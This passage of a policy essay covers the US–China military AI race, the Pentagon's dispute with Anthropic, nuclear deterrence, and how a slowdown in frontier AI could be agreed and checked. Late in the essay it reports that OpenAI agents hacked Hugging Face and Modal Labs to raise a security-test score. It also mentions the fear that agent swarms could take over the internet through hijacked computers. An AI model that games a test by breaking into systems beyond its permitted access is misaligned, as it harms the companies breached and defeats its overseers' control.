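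He illustrates the economics with the Red Sea, where the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, attacked American ships with drones that cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. The US Navy shot at the drones with missiles that cost $2 million, or 40 to 100 times as much. The United States can afford that against a militia, but against China, which makes most of the world's small commercial drones, it would run out of missiles first.

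Jamming has made some autonomy necessary for drones. When a jammer cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, a small chip on the drone can lock onto a target and steer the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But the chip is cheap and the software runs without a data centre, so a lead in compute does little to stop other countries from copying the technology.

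Militaries are copying each other's drones quickly. In 2024, Russia began using large numbers of drones controlled through a thin glass fibre, which jammers can't block, and Ukraine was fielding many of its own the following year. Russia mass-produces a version of Iran's Shahed attack drone. Even the United States has copied the Shahed, and it sent its version, LUCAS, to the Middle East in December 2025. Scharre (2026) concludes that the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, and calls the Iran conflict the country's first taste of this new kind of war.

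Stealth shows what a more durable lead looks like. Horowitz explains that the technology was expensive and complicated and had no commercial market, so a rival had to pay for all the research itself. Large autonomous aircraft may be closer to stealth than to the drones in Ukraine. The American company Anduril has begun producing one, called Fury, in Ohio. But China showed several models of drone meant to fly alongside fighter jets at its parade in Beijing in September 2025, according to The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, so the United States doesn't have this field to itself. (A parade shows that a country has built something, not that it works.)

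When both sides have them, cheap drones mostly make it dangerous to move, which favours the defender. Thousands of drones around Taiwan might stop a Chinese invasion fleet, which could be very valuable to the United States but would be a much smaller achievement than dominating China.

### Cyber operations

The case that frontier models could give a decisive lead is strongest in hacking. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Emil Michael has described models such as Anthropic's Mythos as "cyber weapons". CIA director John Ratcliffe said it would not be wrong to compare AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons".

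The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, uses the AI model Mythos for both attack and defence, according to officials in a New York Times article, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency has the model on an "experimental" basis and uses it to test the American military's networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One recently departed official said that giving the model up would have been "unilateral disarmament". None of the officials claimed publicly that Mythos had disabled a major power's defences, though they would probably keep such a success secret.

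How long a lead like this lasts depends on two delays. Suppose a program has 60 serious flaws that the attacker's model can find, and the defender's older model finds 40 of them. If the defender repairs those 40, the attacker has 20 left to use. A few months later the defender gets a model as good as the attacker's, finds the other 20 and repairs them too. The attacker's advantage has lasted only as long as its lead in models plus the time the repairs took. (The numbers are again invented.)

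Defenders have some advantages. A software company can examine its own code before anyone else sees it, and it has to repair a flaw only once for all its customers. An attacker also risks revealing a flaw by using it. But customers can take a very long time to install a repair. A water company that can't shut down its control system may leave a known flaw open for years, and better models then help the attacker more than the defender. China broke into American power, water and telephone networks, in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, without having the best models.

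The American government is trying to make the most of its head start. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of new models. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, wants the Pentagon to go further by placing staff inside AI companies, then arranging a period of exclusive military access to powerful models before they go on sale. This would lengthen the military's lead over Chinese users and slow distillation. But banks and hospitals that need the best model for defence would have to wait for it, unless they also got access during that period.

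To win a war, a country also has to combine hacking with other kinds of force. Russia disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network as its invasion of Ukraine began in 2022. The attack disrupted Ukrainian communications, but Ukraine found replacements, and its army stopped the advance on Kyiv. A much stronger AI might disable far more systems at once, but the attacker would still need forces ready to exploit the confusion before engineers restored the systems.

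### Logistics, office work and the count of users

In a war over Taiwan, American forces would have to move fuel, spare parts and ammunition across the Pacific under attack. AI could help by predicting which parts will fail and planning safer routes. If better maintenance raised the share of a fleet's aircraft that were fit to fly from 60% to 66%, the effect would be like having 10% more aircraft. Uncrewed transport may help too. Soldier Systems published a manufacturer's announcement that its modified Black Hawk helicopter had flown logistics missions autonomously in 2026, under remote supervision. These gains are useful, but planning software cannot supply missiles that have not been built.

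The department's use of AI has grown fastest in office work. Michael said that the number of AI users there had risen from under 70,000 to 1.7 million in six to eight months, which would be more than half of the department's three million staff. In December 2025 he had described the department as vastly underusing the technology.

The figure of 1.7 million users shows that many people have tried AI, but not how much of their work it has changed. Fudan University, in Shanghai, cites tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of AI agents. Even 50 million prompts would be only about 30 per user, although the two figures may not cover the same period. Much of this use is ordinary paperwork on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot service. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) described the American military's use of chatbots in March as still in a "trial phase".

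Paperwork matters at the Pentagon, which takes years to buy a weapon. But to fight better, it also has to connect its services, which have long struggled to share data. Since 2019 it has worked on a network that would link every sensor to every commander. According to CSIS, government auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide this work and had not set concrete goals for it. Its 2027 budget asks for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, partly to speed up this work.

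### The dispute with Anthropic

The American lead in AI belongs to companies, and in 2026 the Pentagon lost the use of one of the best, Anthropic. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Claude was the first frontier model on those networks, and it later ran Maven's language features. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a new contract, worth $200 million according to reporting quoted by Currier (2026).

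The dispute began when the Pentagon and Anthropic renegotiated their agreement and the Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. Officials say that Anthropic first asked for 25 pages of restrictions, and that months of talks reduced these to two. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth objected that the missile maker Raytheon doesn't tell the armed forces how to use its missiles. He thought the government should make such decisions, and set a deadline of 27 February 2026.

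Anthropic refused to give way. The Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", which requires military contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using it within six months. American forces attacked Iran the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, and the Pentagon found that it had barred itself from using what might be the most powerful hacking tool in existence. "Panic set in", a former official told The New York Times. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, got an exception. But when a reporter asked Michael in May whether Anthropic could get back into favour, he answered "not at the Department of War".

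In mid-July the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September. Within a month it told them they could disregard the order pending the outcome of the litigation. As of mid-August 2026 the dispute was unresolved. Pentagon officials said that the ban itself was absolute, that nearly all of their systems had switched to other models, and that Maven no longer used Claude.

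The quarrel probably harmed the department less than one might expect, because the United States has several leading AI companies. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have all agreed to supply models for classified networks, and an official said the department had integrated a new version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release. But the exception for the NSA suggests substitutes work less well for hacking.

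China's government can more easily order its AI companies to help the armed forces, but their models are weaker.

### China's armed forces

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes no count of AI users comparable to Michael's, so researchers study what it tries to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of its public requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024, concentrating on those for AI in command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The US military uses AI in much the same areas. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but they don't show what works or what its units use.

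American models are helping China catch up. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). This kind of training, called distillation, therefore shortens the American military lead as well as the lead in commercial models.

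Chinese companies are also watching American forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one of them, MizarVision, says it located American weapons in the Middle East before the Iran war and worked out how carrier groups refuel. Another says it found more than 100 American warships in a few days by combining ship and flight data. The Daily Herald reports that American officials doubt the companies' claims to have tracked stealth aircraft. But the claims about ships are more plausible, because ships are large and slow and much of the data is public or for sale.

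The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, while the US military has now used AI in thousands of strikes and learned from a terrible failure in Minab where its procedures fall short. That experience may be more valuable than a few months' lead in models, if the department studies its mistakes. China has an advantage in factories, which would matter more in a long war. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to tell which military is adopting AI faster overall.

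### Why nuclear weapons limit dominance

Even a country that could win every conventional battle with China would have to worry that China would use nuclear weapons if it were losing. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 nuclear warheads. A few of them could kill millions of Americans. As long as some would survive an American attack, the United States can't force China to accept terms that its leaders consider worse than nuclear war. The United States could still defeat China in a limited war or threaten it with smaller penalties, but that would fall far short of military dominance.

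AI could change this only by helping the United States destroy nearly all the warheads or stop those that remain. A simple formula shows how demanding the task is:

warheads that arrive = N × (1 − f) × (1 − d)

N is the number of warheads, f is the share destroyed before launch, and d is the share that missile defences stop. With 600 warheads, the average results are as follows.

| Destroyed before launch | No missile defence | Defence stops half | Defence stops 90% |
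|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| 99% | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

An attack that destroyed 99% of the warheads, followed by a defence that stopped 90% of the rest, would still leave about a 45% chance that at least one got through. The attacker could have fewer than 600 to destroy, since China keeps many warheads in storage and some of its missiles can't reach the United States. The formula also treats each warhead separately, but a single breakthrough, such as a way to block every launch order, could defeat them all at once. Believers in a decisive strategic advantage have this kind of capability in mind.

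Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, made the leading case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. They argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were eroding the protection that hardened silos and concealment had given these forces. A mobile missile is hard to find because it can hide anywhere in a large area, but radar satellites and drones can search that area repeatedly, and AI can analyze the images immediately. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* reports that Chinese experts worry about American efforts to track such missiles from space.

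Submarines are even harder to find. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the Australian National University, judged that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s, as AI combined faint signals from many kinds of sensor. That would matter less to China than to the United States, because China keeps most of its warheads on land. A country hunting submarines would also have to keep its sensors working in wartime, and Chinese experts already consider the American undersea surveillance network vulnerable, according to Military Times.

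The side hiding its launchers can also use AI to design better decoys, send out false signals and learn which patterns give the launchers away. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI might help deception more than detection. Nobody knows which AI will help more, and a government planning a first strike would have to be almost certain that it could find the launchers.

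Better software would help missile defence by telling warheads from decoys and assigning interceptors faster, but the main obstacles are physical. An interceptor in orbit has only a few minutes to reach a rising missile, and most satellites are over the wrong part of the earth at any moment. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that countering a salvo of ten North Korean missiles would take about 16,000 space-based interceptors. The Trump administration's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, depends on AI, but AI can't shorten the distances interceptors must travel. It could eventually make them much cheaper to build, which would help more than better software.

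Chinese military researchers still take the danger seriously. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has found that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, much as Americans once overestimated Soviet missiles. Even an exaggerated fear can lead China to build more weapons or prepare to launch them sooner, which would make an accidental war more likely.

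China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and in July 2026 tested a long-range missile from a submarine. Experts disagree about how much of the build-up is a response to American technology, but it offsets that technology either way. Forecasters widely expect China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. If an American attack destroyed 99% of them, ten would survive on average instead of six. The United States would have to destroy 99.4% to keep the average at six.

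## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown. The next day President Trump played down such calls, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On 14 September, three weeks after the Breitbart interview, Emil Michael told Fox News that a treaty would be naive and counterproductive, "especially when the U.S. is ahead".

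### The case against a treaty

A country that is ahead gives up more by stopping. If the American lead grows because AI speeds up AI research, a halt would make the United States give up that future growth, while China would avoid falling further behind. China could also use the time to build power stations and chip factories, spread existing models through its industry, and try to steal or distil American models that were no longer improving.

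Cheating would be hard to detect, and harder in China than in the United States. If an American company broke an agreement, its employees could tell a newspaper or a member of Congress, but a Chinese engineer who reported a violation would risk prison. So China might break the agreement while the United States kept it, and Washington might find out only after losing its lead.

But a leader is also in the best position to bargain, and it can ask for terms that preserve its lead. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three fifths of the battleship tonnage that Britain and the United States each kept. An AI agreement could similarly cap computing capacity at unequal levels. A follower may not accept such terms forever, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, but the limits held for about fourteen years.

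Suppose Michael is right that the winner of the AI race will dominate economically and militarily. If China expects to come second, it then has a strong reason to want a treaty that ends the race, but also a strong reason to cheat on it. His objection to a treaty is therefore strong if a violation could stay hidden long enough to matter, and much weaker if inspectors could catch it early. Anyone worried about losing control of AI also has to weigh the risk of a bad treaty against the risk of having none.

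### Proposals to pace the frontier

The people building AI have become some of the most prominent supporters of preparing for a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it. A few days later, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

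They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, including technical methods and rules. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want mechanisms ready for later and aren't asking anyone to slow down now. The request doesn't mention China, though an international effort that left China out would have little point.

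A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a longtime supporter of fast progress, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

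Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants the slowdown to start now. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that today's models are worth studying. He believes even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

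In the first step of his plan, each AI company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of this coordination would be legally difficult. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

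Amodei wants China to cooperate on the pace of AI, but he also wants Washington to keep China behind. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that Amodei asked the government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and still wants the United States to combine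 export controls with talks with China.

So Amodei agrees with Michael that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, despite the quarrel between his company and Michael's department. They disagree about whether the United States can risk giving up part of its lead for the sake of safety. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer. Export controls hold back cheaper Chinese competitors, and a rule that slowed every American company would stop the others from overtaking Anthropic while it tested its models. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge is a good reason to examine the plan's details, but Anthropic would also have to obey the speed limits.

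### China's response

The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered the September essay within two days. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was full of measures to contain China.

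The American government hadn't proposed slowing down, so none of this was a refusal. China's leaders speak in favour of AI safety. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, wants faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. But these statements are about managing risks, which a government can favour while developing AI as fast as possible.

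Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the same article, says Beijing has trouble seeing what cooperation would consist of when the United States wants help with safety but restricts China's access to computing power. To Chinese leaders, a slowdown combined with export controls could look like an offer to stay in second place. Amodei's plan offers China a safer world in return, which its leaders would value only if they share his fear of losing control of AI. He would have a better chance of persuading them if the United States also offered something tangible, such as chips in exchange for inspections.

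### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Both leaders agreed to use the Trump administration's name for AI. The next exchange was due by November. The governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they promised faster work on military crisis communications.

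Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. It could still be useful if, say, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing mistook this for an attack by the US government. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, said that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do, as DiMolfetta and Robles (2026) report in *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*. But a channel works only if both sides answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

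Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made clear that the dialogue was not the start of a treaty, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States had asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, puts more weight on what they had in common. It reports that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. Both accounts can be true, since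 Trump could welcome cooperation on AI while opposing rules about it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and Xinhua's report doesn't mention one.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the most specific claim. The day after the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control. If Bessent's account is right, the agreement goes beyond one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear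 weapons. But it would change little in practice. American officers already approve the targets that Maven suggests, which didn't prevent the strike on the school in Minab, and each government can decide for itself which actions are "major". The agreement also doesn't affect how fast anyone develops AI. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition, in which he wanted American companies to keep their lead.

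That same week, on Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The rule on renting took effect on the day the presidents met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug but no settlement of the dispute over chips. Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy with a licence, because it is trying to develop its own. If so, Washington would probably have to offer something better than the H200 in exchange for inspections.

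Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as the unresolved issues. The United States has asked the G20 to leave AI alone, so the summit is an unlikely place to agree on a slowdown.

Michael's remark on Fox News implies that no useful treaty was within reach, though it wasn't a precise forecast. By late November the two governments had agreed to talk, to report incidents and, according to Bessent, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they had not agreed to slow down. Michael would have expected this, but it's weak evidence that he was right about China. His own government opposed global rules and neither president publicly proposed a slowdown, so nobody has found out what China would accept.

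### If American companies slowed down alone

Without an agreement, the United States could still slow its own companies by law, as Amodei proposes. How long it could do so before China caught up depends on the size of its lead and on how much it slowed. Suppose the United States is L months ahead, measured at China's pace, and from now on advances at a fraction r of that pace. Each month it then loses 1 − r months of its lead, so

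months until China catches up = L / (1 − r)

Most careful estimates in 2026 put the lead between four and eight months.

| American pace compared with China's | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half | 8 months | 16 months |
| Three quarters | 16 months | 32 months |
| Nine tenths | 40 months | 80 months |

A complete stop would use up the American lead within months, which supports Michael's objection, but a mild slowdown could last for years. If American companies are now advancing faster than Chinese ones, they could slow down somewhat without losing any ground.

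The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law is harder to place in the table. If developers made no progress during a 90-day wait, one wait would use up three quarters of a four-month lead, or about three eighths of an eight-month one. The actual loss should be smaller, because developers could keep working during the wait, though without the new model's help. If tighter chip controls lengthened the American lead by three months, that alone would offset one complete 90-day stop.

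If the United States slowed down, China might slow down too. A Chinese developer that distils American models would learn less from them if they improved more slowly, and it can't overtake them by copying alone. But some American researchers might move to countries without limits on the pace of AI development, and customers might switch to Chinese models once those were nearly as good.

The government would also need to know how much of the lead was left. Estimates of China's lag differ by a month or two even for published models, and companies can keep unpublished models secret. With an eight-month lead, the United States could spend three or four months on safety and still have a reasonable margin. If the lead were only four months, a two-month error in the estimate would be half of it.

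### How inspectors could check a slowdown

The easiest thing to limit is compute, because chips are physical objects and large training runs need a great many of them. The compute in a run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use × seconds

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts to apply, would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. The chips would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. The largest runs are several times bigger.

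Counting chips is the first step. A handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips and the memory that goes with them, so governments could register each chip at the factory and track it from owner to owner. This wouldn't account for the millions already sold. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Unless American researchers can narrow that range, a count that began today would start with great uncertainty about how many chips are already in China. Inspectors would also need access to Huawei's production, which Beijing treats as sensitive.

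Inspectors could then visit the data centres. They can find the large ones from space by their cooling equipment and power lines, and Epoch AI has already estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia this way. On the ground, they could compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and check that the number of chips fits the electricity the site uses.

A chip's presence doesn't show what it is doing. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed a way to monitor this. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would check that the records could have produced the snapshots. They wouldn't have to look at every chip. If a banned run uses a share f of the registered chips and inspectors check n of them at random, then

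chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a country secretly used 29,000 of its million registered chips, f would be 2.9%, and a hundred checks would catch it about 95% of the time. So inspectors could monitor registered chips with few checks, provided the chips saved accurate snapshots, and a country that wanted to cheat would do better to use unregistered chips.

Building a hidden data centre with 29,000 chips would be a large project but possible for a state, and cheating would become easier every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years later a cheat could get the same result with about 3,600 chips and five megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they restricted a lot of harmless computing, or accept that the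 agreement would only slow AI development temporarily.

Training has also become harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, a model attempts a task thousands of times, and most of this looks the same to a monitoring device as a model serving customers. If AI does the research, a company could make important progress for months by running existing models, without any large training runs. A limit on training runs would therefore not restrict the part of AI development that worries Amodei most.

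Secrecy is another obstacle. An inspector who can see how a company trains its best model can learn how to copy it, and the United States, being ahead, has more to lose. One proposed solution is a sealed machine that experts from both countries build and examine together. It would check the data and report only whether a training run had broken the rules. Nuclear scientists have worked on similar devices to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six fairly independent methods, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually rely on these methods in combination, but say engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the tools.

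Amodei's embedded evaluators avoid some of the technical problems, because people who work inside a company can notice things that chips don't record. He takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators could convince each American company that the others were slowing down too. It is much harder to imagine the United States and China checking each other this way, since Chinese officials would have to work in Anthropic's offices and Americans in DeepSeek's.

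### What Cold War arms control can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little but still limited their most dangerous weapons, usually where each could check that the other was complying. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, because each could detect the other's tests there from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would allow only three. In 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. By 1987 they trusted inspections enough to abolish a whole class of missiles, and each country had inspectors living beside a missile factory in the other.

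The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. This is the best historical support for Michael's fear of cheating. AI resembles biology in some ways that make cheating hard to detect, since the same laboratory can do both useful and forbidden work and a small site may be enough. But AI needs large numbers of chips, which makes it easier to monitor than biological weapons work, at least for now.

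The Cold War also offers evidence on whether a country should refuse limits while it is ahead. During the talks that led to the 1972 agreement, the United States was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. American negotiators didn't get a ban, partly because their government was reluctant to give up the advantage. A few years later the Soviet Union fielded its own, on bigger missiles that could carry more warheads, and American planners began to fear that a Soviet strike could destroy their missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had led much of the diplomacy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought the consequences through more carefully. A country that expects its rival to catch up may do better to accept limits early. The example doesn't apply if the lead will last or grow until it is decisive.

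In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed putting all nuclear technology under international control but keeping its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. China could reject an AI slowdown for the same reason if the agreement kept American companies ahead and Chinese ones short of chips.

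The comparison has limits. A slowdown in AI would reduce private companies' revenue and deprive everybody else of some useful products, whereas missiles earned nobody any money. A software update can also make a model far more capable overnight, while a missile stayed the same from one inspection to the next. Arms control was also slow, and the talks on missile launchers took two and a half years. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of task that AI can complete would double eight times in that period, so a treaty could easily cover systems that no longer mattered by the time negotiators finished it.

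The United States and China would save time by settling the technical questions first, and "Pacing the Frontier" calls for roughly this. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, five years before their governments signed the test ban.
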